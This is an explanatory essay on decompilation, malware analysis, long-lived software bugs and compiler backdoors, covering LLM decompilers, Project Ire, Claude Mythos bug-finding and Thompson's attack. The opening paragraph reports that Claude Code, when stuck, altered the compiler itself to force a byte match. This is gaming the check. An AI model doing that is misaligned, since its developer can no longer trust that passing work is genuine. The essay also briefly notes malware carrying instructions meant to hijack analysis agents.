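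The *Klonoa* developer uses AI for most of the work. Early in the project, Claude Code got stuck and modified the compiler to get a match. The developer at first thought this was justified, since such an early game might have used an older, unknown version of the compiler, but more experienced people dismissed the change as a cheat. The developer now sees "cognitive debt" as the project's main risk, because code can accumulate faster than its owner comes to understand it.

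Part of the dispute depends on what the AI is writing. A matched function compiles to the same bytes as the original whoever wrote it, so comparing the bytes answers doubts about its accuracy, though not about its readability or the ethics of using AI. A PC port has to differ from the original, so people can judge it only by testing it. The author's care therefore matters much more for ports, and most complaints about quality concern them.

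### How well do language models decompile?

Language models have not replaced ordinary decompilers. Shimane and colleagues found that researchers still separate code from data and recover control flow mostly by older methods. They use machine learning mainly to suggest names, tidy a decompiler's output or translate a binary into source code in one step. Most of the machine-learning studies measure success by how closely the output resembles a reference, and far fewer run the code.

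Cleaner decompiled code can be less faithful to the original program. Liu and colleagues tested LLM4Decompile, a language model that rewrites Ghidra's output as cleaner C. On the library functions, it raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. The model replaced Ghidra's placeholders with plausible types and constants, some of them wrong. Across the systems tested, 53% of the compiled library functions with invented fields, types or calls behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. Harder functions may lead to more inventions, so this does not prove that the inventions caused all of the errors. Another system, which made lighter edits to Ghidra's output, preserved behaviour in 69% of cases.

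Ordinary tests missed many of these errors. One function converts a position into a column and row on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. It came with ten tests, none of which reached the last band. The model SK2Decompile produced a version that passed all ten but merged the fixed width of six with the variable width of the last band. Given position 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, it returned column 8, row −2, instead of column 12, row 6. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that passed all their supplied tests, 4.9% failed on other inputs.

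The errors can also hide the flaws an analyst is looking for. For 25 of the 287 vulnerable functions, LLM4Decompile's version compiled but no longer crashed on the input that exposed the vulnerability. This never happened with Ghidra's own output.

Kohli and colleagues compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five levels of optimisation, with and without names. Decompilation systems performed worse as optimisation increased, but removing the names made little difference to the best ones. The best system overall compiled and ran its own output and used the results to correct it. In a smaller test, a general-purpose model recovered working C from 47% of binaries written in C, but its success rate for recovering C++, Go, Rust, Fortran or Ada was only 1–13%. Most of the C++ and Rust versions compiled, but the test program could not call them because the model had got their inputs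 or outputs wrong. The test used only 50 functions per language and a fairly small model, so a stronger model might do much better.

Bi and colleagues applied the hobbyists' method to this problem. Their system, Echo, generates several versions of a function, compiles them, and keeps those whose instructions are closest to the original. It then uses the remaining differences to repair them. Some differences are easy to interpret, like the signed and unsigned loads in the *Snowboard Kids 2* example, but others require arithmetic. In one program, the compiler had turned a test for divisibility by 11 into a multiplication by 3,123,612,579, followed by a comparison with 390,451,572. In 32-bit arithmetic, this multiplication divides every multiple of 11 by 11, giving at most 390,451,572, and turns every other number into something larger. Echo's small decompilation model produced 3 instead of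 11, so the system passes cases like this to a larger model that can do the calculation.

Echo exactly matched 22 of 62 functions from Mirai, malware that attacks internet-connected devices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, since superseded, matched 5 on its first attempt and 8 when given up to 20 attempts per function. It matched only 3 when it worked as an agent through Codex, perhaps because it had to handle many functions in one session. These rates are much lower than the hobbyists', but the task was harder in some ways. The systems had to work without Mirai's compiler settings, while Lewis's agents worked with a known compiler and could consult a growing collection of matched functions from the same game. Lewis's agents also kept trying for longer, and one function took Claude 87 attempts.

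## How do analysts understand malware, which is written to resist them?

Whoever writes a malicious program, or malware, does not want anyone to understand it. The names in the code may be missing or false, and some instructions may be there only to waste a reader's time. Analysts cope by leaving most of the code unread. They want to know whether a file is malicious, what it does, how to detect it and how to stop it, but they usually don't need to answer all of these questions. O'Reilly's *General Rules for Malware Analysis* advises beginners to concentrate on the key features, because most malware is too large and complex for anyone to understand every detail.

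### From triage to a detection rule

For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies. How deeply they analyzed malware depended on their goal. One only collected file fingerprints and internet addresses to block. Twelve wanted to know what the malware did to a computer or network, and seven tracked the attackers' methods.

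Analysts start with triage, deciding which files to examine. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 300,000 new malware samples a day. The analysts in the 2021 study typically examined between 5 and 20 a week. Software compares each new file with known malware, and variants of known families get lower priority. One analyst cared only about new malware because most malware is active for only hours or days.

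The next step is usually to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated and often simulated computer that records what the program changes and which servers it contacts. Fifteen of the 21 analysts ran each sample for less than five minutes, mainly because computing resources were limited. Someone still has to interpret the record, since Windows and ordinary applications also change files and contact servers. One analyst said this normal activity tricks a lot of people. Like any test, a sandbox run shows only what the program did on one occasion, so a clean record doesn't prove that the program is harmless.

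Many analysts read code only when the sandbox leaves a question unanswered. One described running a sample in a simulated computer, then on a real one in case it had detected the simulation, and reading the code only if both attempts failed. By then the analyst has something specific to look for, such as the condition the program was waiting for. Analysts whose clients want a list of everything the malware can do, such as recording keystrokes, rely more on reading code, because the program may never do these things in a sandbox.

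Malware analysis often produces a detection rule. The simplest kind lists a file's hash, or fingerprint, and stops working if the malware's author changes a single byte. A behavioural rule describes what the program does, such as the files and settings it creates, so it can catch versions that nobody has examined. To write one, an analyst must know which actions distinguish the malware from legitimate software, but can ignore most of the code.

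In *Malware Analysis Cheat Sheet*, Zeltser advises analysts to treat the results of automated triage as theories and to repeat the later steps until they have met their objectives. This is the only stopping rule. In *Mastering 4 Stages of Malware Analysis*, he points out that each stage takes more effort and a rarer skill than the one before. An expert who keeps studying a file after answering the question therefore delays work on the next one.

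### What resistance costs the analyst

Nearly all malware resists analysis in some way. A packed program keeps its real code compressed or encrypted until it runs, so analysts can read little of it at first. They often let the program unpack itself in a sandbox. Seven interviewees in the 2021 study called unpacking time-consuming, and three said the effort taught them nothing useful about the malware.

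Obfuscation makes code harder to follow without changing what it does, for example by adding pointless instructions or scrambling the order of the code. Compilers do something similar by accident when they optimise. In a later study, Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed 24 experts, nine of whom named obfuscation as the hardest obstacle they routinely face. Six named a related trick, arranging the bytes so that tools decode them as the wrong instructions. The analyst then has to correct the tool's output, which one expert said is very hard to automate.

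Some malware does nothing if it detects a sandbox or doesn't find signs of its intended victims, so an analyst can learn very little from a clean record. Fifteen of the 24 experts respond by finding the check that stopped the program, getting past it, and running the program until it stops again, which they may have to do many times for one file. Even so, only two called sandbox evasion the hardest obstacle, and one of the experts explained that analysts can simply run the sample on a real computer instead.

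Yong Wong and colleagues found 19 papers on defeating obfuscation, as many as on sandbox evasion, so the difficulty may be partly in putting the methods into practice. An analyst in the 2021 study had read academic papers but found it hard to apply methods from labs where researchers controlled the inputs and outputs.

### WannaCry: stopped before anyone understood it

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world, including many in Britain's National Health Service, and demanding a ransom. The researcher Marcus Hutchins describes that day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017).

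Hutchins ran a copy of WannaCry in the afternoon and saw it try to contact a web domain that nobody owned, so he registered the domain. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such domains in the past year, because infected computers then contact a researcher's server, which can count them. He did not know what this one was for. Soon afterwards, another analyst asked for his copy and could not get it to do anything. Hutchins was too busy keeping his servers running to find out why.

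At 6:23 that evening, Hutchins asked an employee to check the code in case the domain changed over time. About five minutes later, the employee reported that registering the domain had triggered the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite conclusion with a screenshot of the code. Hutchins could not tell from the screenshot who was right, because the code tried to contact the domain and the effect depended on what another function did with the result.

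Hutchins ran WannaCry twice to test the domain's effect. The program did nothing when it could reach the domain, and it encrypted his files when he blocked the connection. He then read the code and confirmed that WannaCry exited if the domain responded, so the registration had been protecting newly infected computers since the afternoon.

The runs showed what the check did, but not why it was there. Some people thought the malware's writers had built in a kill switch in case something went wrong. Hutchins thought it was a badly designed test for sandboxes. Some sandboxes answer every request, even for domains that don't exist, so an answer from an unregistered domain would suggest that the malware was running in one. If so, registering the domain had made every infected computer look like a sandbox to the malware. This is a plausible guess about the writers' intentions, but the protection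 worked whether or not the guess was right.

The protection covered only one version, and Hutchins warned the next day that the attackers could remove the check and try again. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample with a different domain. Check Point registered that domain too, and at one point received about one connection a second.

### Stuxnet: months of work on one program

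Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and its final target was industrial machinery. Most of the dates below come from the *Stuxnet dossier*, which the security company Symantec published in September 2010 and revised four times. The control-systems specialist Ralph Langner led a separate investigation, and the date of his finding comes from Langner (2011).

| Date | What investigators and companies did |
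|---|---|
| 17 June 2010 | The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reports a worm that spreads through a flaw in Windows shortcuts |
| 13 July | Symantec gives the worm its own detection, having previously caught it as a generic Trojan horse |
| 2 August | Microsoft fixes the shortcut flaw |
| 6 August | Symantec reports that the worm can alter the code in industrial controllers and hide the change |
| 3 November | Symantec adds a description of what an altered controller does |
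| 15 November | Langner reports that the worm can feed a controller recorded data in place of real readings |
| 11 February 2011 | Symantec traces infections back to five organisations and confirms Langner's finding, without crediting him |

Within seven weeks of the first report, antivirus software could detect Stuxnet and Microsoft had closed one of the main routes by which it spread, but nobody had yet published what it did to machinery. Analysts did not work that out until the autumn. The code acted only on controllers connected to at least 33 motor drives that were made by either an Iranian or a Finnish manufacturer and ran within a certain range of speeds. It waited for days or weeks, briefly changed the motors' speed, and then let them run normally again.

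None of this identified a particular plant. Even in February 2011, Symantec's summary described the target as a facility probably in Iran, "such as a gas pipeline or power plant". Symantec noted in a later chapter that a second attack routine was written for six groups of 164 devices, which could be centrifuges for enriching uranium. Langner's team concluded that the target was Iran's nuclear programme, but Langner says nobody wanted to believe this for months. To reach that conclusion, an analyst needed to know what kind of plant has such equipment.

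Analysts also learned more about Stuxnet by collecting more copies of it. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through, but in September 2010 Symantec had too few copies to learn much from these records, according to its *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*. By February 2011 it had 3,280 copies and could trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran.

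Symantec could not determine exactly what the second attack routine would have done, because it was unfinished and inactive and lacked a block of data that it needed. Findings From the Field's *Symantec dossier updated v1.4* (2011) reports that Langner's team disagreed with Symantec's account in several ways. An older version of the malware later helped analysts understand the routine. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes this version, which was in circulation by November 2007 and attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz by closing valves.

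The total work this took is hard to estimate. Dozens of researchers spent months on Stuxnet, according to Nextgov's *How digital detectives deciphered Stuxnet* (2011), and Langner's team continued for three years. A writer at the security company ESET complained in WeLiveSecurity's *Stuxnet wired but unplugged* (2011) that press coverage had overlooked almost everyone except Symantec and Langner. Stuxnet may well have taken longer to understand than to write, if Symantec was right to guess that five to ten core developers could have created it in about six months, not counting testers and managers.

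### How well does automated analysis work?

Very few files get that much attention, so companies want software to do more of the reading. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced an AI agent that receives a file with no information about its origin, examines it with decompilers and other tools, and judges whether it is malicious. Two measures of its performance are precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that it flags.

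On public collections of Windows drivers, some of them known to be malicious, Ire had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83. Microsoft then tried it on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. Precision fell only to 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26.

At those rates, for every 1,000 malicious files in the queue, Ire would catch 260, miss 740, and wrongly flag about 32 harmless files. Microsoft also reports that Ire flagged 4% of the harmless files. Together, the three figures imply that a little over half of the files in the test were malicious, as were roughly half of the files Ire did not flag. A file Ire did not flag was therefore only slightly less likely to be malicious than one picked from the queue at random. Microsoft could act on most of Ire's alarms, which would save experts work on the malware it caught,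 but experts would still have to examine everything else. Easier files never reached this queue, so Ire's results don't show that Microsoft's products miss three quarters of all malware.

These scores depend on human judgement, because no program can check a verdict. Protection against reverse engineering is ambiguous evidence, since harmless software can also have it. The experts also make mistakes. Mike Walker of Microsoft told Help Net Security (*Project Ire*) that Ire had contradicted a human expert in several cases and turned out to be right.

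Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, published in June 2026, describes a more recent example. Ire classified a file as malicious when only 1 of 72 security products on the scanning site VirusTotal had flagged it. A week later, 7 of 70 flagged it. Microsoft's staff already had reason to suspect the file because they had found it by searching for behaviour like that of a known malware family, but Ire did not have this information.

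Malware analysts can't rely on names as maintainers do, because the names may be misleading. One function's name in the file suggested that it dealt with a network driver, but the function made the malware start whenever the user logged in. Ire noted the suspicious name without claiming that the program intercepted network traffic. The file also contained the text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which includes the name of a known group of attackers. Ire did not name an author, and Microsoft's staff left the authorship open because anyone could have planted the text, perhaps to mislead a language model.

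This is one successful case, and it doesn't show whether recall on hard files has improved since 2025. AI models' general skill at reverse engineering has improved. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the binary challenges in SRE-Bench on its first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, SRE-Bench uses private programs and does not test malware detection. Academic work on AI agents for malware is also sparse, and the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists only two papers.

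Analysts who use these agents still check the results themselves. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) allows an agent to plan the work, run the tools and interpret the output, but leaves the analyst to verify the findings and take responsibility for the conclusions. Zeltser also recommends hiding earlier reports from the agent, because it might repeat their conclusions, and running the agent inside the isolated lab, because the malware may contain instructions meant to hijack it.

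## Why do serious bugs survive years of expert reading?

Anyone can read the source code of an open-source program, and many programmers have expected this to keep such programs relatively free of bugs. Eric Raymond gave the idea its best-known form in the late 1990s: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called it Linus's law in *Release Early, Release Often*, an account of how Linus Torvalds ran the young Linux project. Raymond meant that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

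Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Later data fit this view. *SoK: From Finding to Deployment* (2026) covers 6,946 Linux kernel bugs that automated testing exposed and developers fixed. The median time from first crash to patch was 35 days, whereas a bug that causes no crash can stay in the code for years.

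Raymond explained the law by saying that more users put a program under more kinds of stress. That exposes a bug only if it causes trouble that somebody notices. He also argued that if the law were false, undiscovered bugs should at some point have brought Linux down, whereas it ran for months or years without stopping. But a vulnerability may need an input that no honest user would send, so a system can run well for decades with one inside it.

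### Heartbleed and Shellshock

Two bugs that became public in 2014 damaged the law's reputation. One, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL, a library that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. To check that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short message and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not compare the message's stated length with its real length, so a sender who overstated the length also got back whatever lay next to the message in memory, possibly including passwords. The faulty code had been in released versions for about two years. A second developer had reviewed it before OpenSSL accepted it, and anyone who read the function closely could have seen the missing check. Neel Mehta of Google found the bug by auditing the code, and engineers at Codenomicon found it independently while working on a testing tool.

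Shellshock, a bug in bash, was about 25 years old when Stéphane Chazelas found it by reasoning about how bash imports functions. Bash is a program that carries out typed commands on most Linux computers. Other programs can pass it the definition of a function as text, and bash also ran any commands that followed the definition. This did little harm in 1989, when the text came from the user's own programs. Web servers later began to pass along text from visitors in the same way, which let strangers run commands. A careful reader in 1989 might not have objected to the code, because the software that made it dangerous did not exist yet.

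### The OpenBSD bug

OpenBSD is an operating system known mainly for its security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 27-year-old flaw in its networking code that let an outsider crash the machine. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw.

A computer that sends data over the internet numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ones have arrived. If some go missing, the receiver can acknowledge the stretches on either side, so the sender resends only what was lost. OpenBSD keeps a list of the missing stretches, or holes. If the receiver has acknowledged bytes 1–10 and 15–20, for example, the list contains one hole, bytes 11–14. A new report can shrink or remove a hole, and can also add one at the end of the list.

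The code lacked two checks. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range fell within the data it was currently sending, but not that the start did. This omission is normally harmless, because a report of bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as a report of bytes 1 to 10.

OpenBSD attaches a new hole to the last one in the list, and the other missing check is whether the list still has one. If a single report removed the only hole and also required a new one, the code would write to an invalid address and crash the machine. To remove the hole, the report must start at or before the hole's first byte, 11 in the example. To add a new one, it must start after the highest byte acknowledged so far, 20, and no number meets both conditions.

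But these numbers have only 32 bits and wrap round to zero, like the sum in `midpoint`. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This is like a clock face on which one hour counts as "before" another if the hand takes less than six hours to move from the first to the second. On this clock, 1 is before 3. But 8 is both before 1 and after 3, because the hand takes five hours to move from 8 to 1 and five hours to move from 3 to 8. If the hole starts at 1 and the highest acknowledged byte is 3, then 8 meets both conditions.

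The comparison works for genuine byte numbers because they lie close together. OpenBSD did not check where a report started, so a false report could start about halfway around the range of numbers, where the comparison can fail.

A reviewer who looked at each piece of this code separately would have had good reason to accept it. The unchecked start does no harm by itself, the list can't be empty at that point with normal numbers, and the subtraction is correct for all genuine traffic. Either of the missing checks would have prevented the crash. Nobody was trying to hide the OpenBSD bug, but it lies in the way the pieces interact, so a reader had to consider them all together and then question something that looked arithmetically impossible. Programmers in Letovsky and Soloway's study misread a counter in a 300-line program because the counter's purpose was clear only from another routine.

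### How long do bugs stay hidden?

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examines more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. It estimates when each one entered the code by tracing the lines around its fix back through the project's history. Individual estimates could be wrong by years, so only the averages are meaningful. Vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average. The average was about two years for Chromium (the browser behind Google Chrome), nearly five for Linux, seven for OpenSSL and almost nine for tcpdump (a tool for inspecting network traffic).

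The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. Half of the vulnerabilities were gone in just under three years, half of the remainder in another three, and so on. Taken at face value, this means a vulnerability that has survived ten years of reading is as likely to be found in the next year as a new one. The study could include only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so it can't show how many are left.

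The vulnerabilities that developers fix have also been getting older, by about 43 days a year on average. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that programmers add vulnerabilities at least as fast as they remove them than that they are clearing a backlog while adding few new ones. Clearing a backlog should have changed the shape of the distribution of ages, which stayed exponential. The researchers find it hopeful that vulnerable code is younger on average than code in general, and that in Chromium the gap has widened. This suggests that the oldest parts have few vulnerabilities left. It could also mean that nobody is searching them, though the researchers doubt this.

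Ordinary bugs are found sooner than vulnerabilities. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 fixed Linux bugs, of which only 158 had an official vulnerability number. Half were fixed within about eight months. The average bug lasted 2.1 years, 13.5% lasted more than five years, and the oldest lasted 20.7. Users complain about ordinary bugs, which may explain part of the difference, but the methods also differ. Qu relied on notes in which developers name the change that introduced a bug, and only 28% of fixes have one. In 30% of cases the person who introduced the bug also fixed it, so having many readers may matter less than Raymond thought.

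One bug in Qu's data lasted from 2006 to 2025, although its cause was a single missing condition. A developer introduced it while fixing a different bug. It made the kernel count the same item twice and therefore never release the item's memory. The developer who fixed it had to run a particular test in a loop for about twenty minutes before anything went wrong.

Qu also reports that developers found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with 0% of those introduced in 2010. The 0% figure is implausible. Developers probably rarely wrote such notes in 2010, and if so, the figures overstate how much detection has improved.

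### Testing the reviewers

In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. The developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code had one planted vulnerability, but the instructions did not mention security. Some participants received a textbook mistake, a database query that included unchecked text from the user. Others received a routine that sold extra days off without ruling out negative numbers, so an employee could buy minus five days and get paid for them. Participants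 found the textbook mistake much more easily. The experimenters then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again, but 60 of the 146 still did not find it.

In a later experiment with 150 participants, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, found that reviewers told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

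These were short pieces of unfamiliar code, and the maintainers of a real project know their program better. But maintainers may not be looking for vulnerabilities either. Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of the review comments in Chromium concern possible security flaws. Adding reviewers who only check whether a feature works does little to help find vulnerabilities. Several studies found that extra reviewers make code more secure, but a study of Chromium contradicted them. Projects may assign more reviewers to their riskiest code, which would make a benefit hard to see.

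### What AI readers found

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve new vulnerabilities. The security company AISLE found all of them with an AI system, though OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits an outside researcher with one. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes AISLE's account, which says that three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000 and that one was older than OpenSSL itself, inherited from an earlier library. OpenSSL rated another as high severity. AISLE has a product to sell, but OpenSSL's maintainers confirmed the flaws and accepted AISLE's patches for five of them.

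The three oldest flaws had survived more than two decades of audits, including the scrutiny that followed Heartbleed. These cases are too few to overturn an average across thousands of vulnerabilities, but they give some support to the worry that old code seems mature partly because people have stopped finding flaws in it.

Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD shows what such reading costs. They gave copies of Claude Mythos Preview a short instruction to find a vulnerability and pointed each copy at a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. Each copy read the code, guessed what was wrong, and ran the program to check. About a thousand runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, found the bug in the list of holes and produced several dozen less serious findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance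 which run would find it.

In a sense, Anthropic paid for the many reviewers that Raymond hoped to attract as volunteers. But volunteers choose what to read and are usually thinking about something other than vulnerabilities, while each copy of the model was assigned a file and told to look for a vulnerability. In *Less is More*, such instructions alone made a large difference to human reviewers.

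Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, was much less impressed. Curl is a program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions and has more than twenty billion installations. In May 2026 he received a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from a Mythos scan of curl's 176,000 lines of code. After several hours of work, his security team agreed with only one, and rated it low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with few false alarms. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, since he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools.

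Stenberg still considers AI readers significantly better than older code analysers, in part because they can detect when code contradicts its own comments or the rules of a protocol. Over the previous eight to ten months, earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Mythos therefore read code from which other tools had just removed the easier bugs. Carlini and colleagues similarly say that reviewers have already found almost all the trivial bugs in any frequently audited software, so the remaining ones are hard to find.

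That may account for the short list from curl, but OpenBSD and OpenSSL had also undergone decades of expert review, and both still contained serious flaws. Curl's developers may have left fewer flaws to find. They limit the size of almost everything the program reads, which rules out many memory errors, and they have rewritten the average line about four times. The searches also differed. Stenberg was judging one report that somebody else had prepared, while Anthropic's researchers made a thousand attempts on OpenBSD. To separate the quality of the model from the condition of the code, somebody would have to run the older and newer tools on the same version of a program with the same budget. Stenberg did not think curl had run out of bugs, and security researchers sent him more reports while he was drafting his post.

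## Can source review find code that was hidden on purpose?

Heartbleed and the OpenBSD bug were mistakes, and anyone who read the right lines of source code closely enough could see them. A backdoor is a hidden function that someone adds on purpose to get access to a system or control over it. Its author tries to keep readers from noticing it, and may leave it out of the source code altogether.

### Thompson's compiler

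In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how to use a compiler to hide code from source review. Unix's C compiler was itself written in C, so each new version had to be compiled by an older one.

Thompson started with a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can store most of its text once and print it twice, first as data and then as code. It can also include any amount of extra code in what it prints.

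He then pointed out that a compiler binary can contain information that is missing from its source code. Suppose programmers want `\v` to stand for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler translates `\v` to 11, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number is no longer in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it.

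Thompson used the same process to pass on a backdoor. He changed the compiler to recognise the source code of `login`, the program that checks passwords, and to add code that accepted a password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added a second change. It recognised the source code of the compiler and inserted both changes, using the self-printing trick. After compiling this version once, an attacker can delete both changes from the source and still get these results:

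| What someone compiles with the altered compiler | What comes out |
|---|---|
| The clean source of `login` | A `login` that also accepts the attacker's password |
| The clean source of the compiler | Another altered compiler |
| Any other program | The correct binary |

Thompson kept the code for decades before anyone asked for it. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) reports that the code dates from 1975 and consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix machine. The unaltered compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. When the altered compiler compiled the clean source, it produced another compiler of 12,918 bytes.

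Thompson once let another group at Bell Labs copy an altered compiler. A bug in his code made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and the group noticed the growth. They eventually broke the self-copying part, but according to Thompson they never found out what it was.

Thompson's demonstration supports the claim that source code alone can't show what the installed programs do. This is narrower than his conclusion that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Someone who has read all the source code for `login` and the compiler knows what an uncompromised compiler would produce from it, but still needs other evidence that the installed binaries match the source. Recompiling everything with the same compiler doesn't provide that evidence, and neither does a proof about the source code.

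The backdoor is still in the binary, where someone reading the machine instructions could find it. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) considers it impractical to keep reviewing the binaries of industrial compilers in that depth. The attack can also fail by accident. Thompson's code looked for one line in `login`, so a maintainer who rewrote that line would have disabled the backdoor without knowing it. Wheeler answers that an attacker's code can look for many different lines.

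Criminals have attacked compilers too, with simpler methods. Wheeler mentions a 2009 virus that altered copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

### Compiling the compiler twice

In 1998, Henry Spencer suggested in a few sentences how to detect Thompson's attack. Wheeler worked the idea out in detail and named it diverse double-compiling. Suppose we have a compiler binary, A, and the source code that supposedly produced it when A compiled itself. The test needs a second, unrelated compiler, T:

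1. Compile A's source with T, and call the result X.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, byte by byte.

X and A will usually contain different instructions, because T chooses instructions differently. But if A is a faithful translation of its source code, X and A are two translations of the same source and must behave alike, so they must produce the same bytes when they compile the same program. A produces A when it compiles its own source. X must therefore also produce A from that source, so its output, Y, will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, X does not, because A was not used to make it. Y then lacks the changes too, and the comparison fails because Y differs from A.

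T can have its own backdoor, as long as the backdoor doesn't affect this test. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers in matching ways to pass the test, and the defender can choose T after the attack.

The argument assumes that T compiles the source correctly and that A's source describes a deterministic compiler, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input. The defender needs the exact source and settings, and if an older version of the compiler produced A, step 1 must use the older version's source. The computer that runs the test must not be part of the attack.

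Wheeler proved formally that the method works under such assumptions, then tried it on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the test detected. However, a mismatch doesn't prove an attack. Cox found that two of his altered compilers differed only because each contained the name of its source file. Many of Wheeler's early attempts with GCC also failed, and he had to work out why.

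A match shows only that the source and the binary correspond. Wheeler explains on a later web page, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that the compiler could still be malicious, but that people can now find out by reading its source. The page describes one real-world use by other people, on the small C compiler GNU Mes. Its developers got identical binaries on three operating systems, but they mainly used different versions of GCC, which Wheeler says adds only limited confidence because the versions are so similar.

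### Reproducible builds

The same comparison works for ordinary programs. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can recreate exactly the same bytes. Hobbyists use this test to check a game's reconstructed source against the original binary, but here people use it to check a binary against its source. The most common obstacles are trivial, such as a binary that contains the build time or directory.

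According to Levsen, independent rebuilds in May 2026 reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in the next release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. In the same month, Gevers (2026) announced in *Re: bits from the release team* that Debian had begun to block new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible. Debian allows exceptions, and packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

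Results elsewhere vary. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, summarises two studies in its July report. One tested 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible. Of these, 83% could still be built, and 94% of those rebuilds were identical. Most of the failures were due to components that were no longer available. The other study used two tools to rebuild popular packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published files, although many of the differences were harmless. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that Python still has no defined way to do reproducible builds.

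Users also need to know that the file they downloaded is the one somebody checked. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular tools for downloading and installing software would detect malicious code added by a compromised server. Only two verified every package they downloaded.

Reproducible builds can't reveal a flaw in the source. Levsen says plainly that insecure software remains insecure when people build it reproducibly.

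### The xz backdoor

In 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan got a backdoor into xz, a data compression library that most Linux systems include. The attacker had spent more than two years becoming a trusted member of the project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how this happened.

Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021. The next month's patch fixed what looked like an obstacle to reproducible builds. In the spring of 2022, people nobody had heard of began to complain that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over the project. The complainers were probably invented, since most of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release.

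The attack itself began in February 2024. Jia Tan put most of the malicious code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and nobody can read such files as source code. The instructions that extracted the code and added it to the library were in a build file that Jia Tan included only in the release archive, the package of source code that Linux distributors download. Release archives often contain build files that the repository lacks, so an extra one did not look suspicious.

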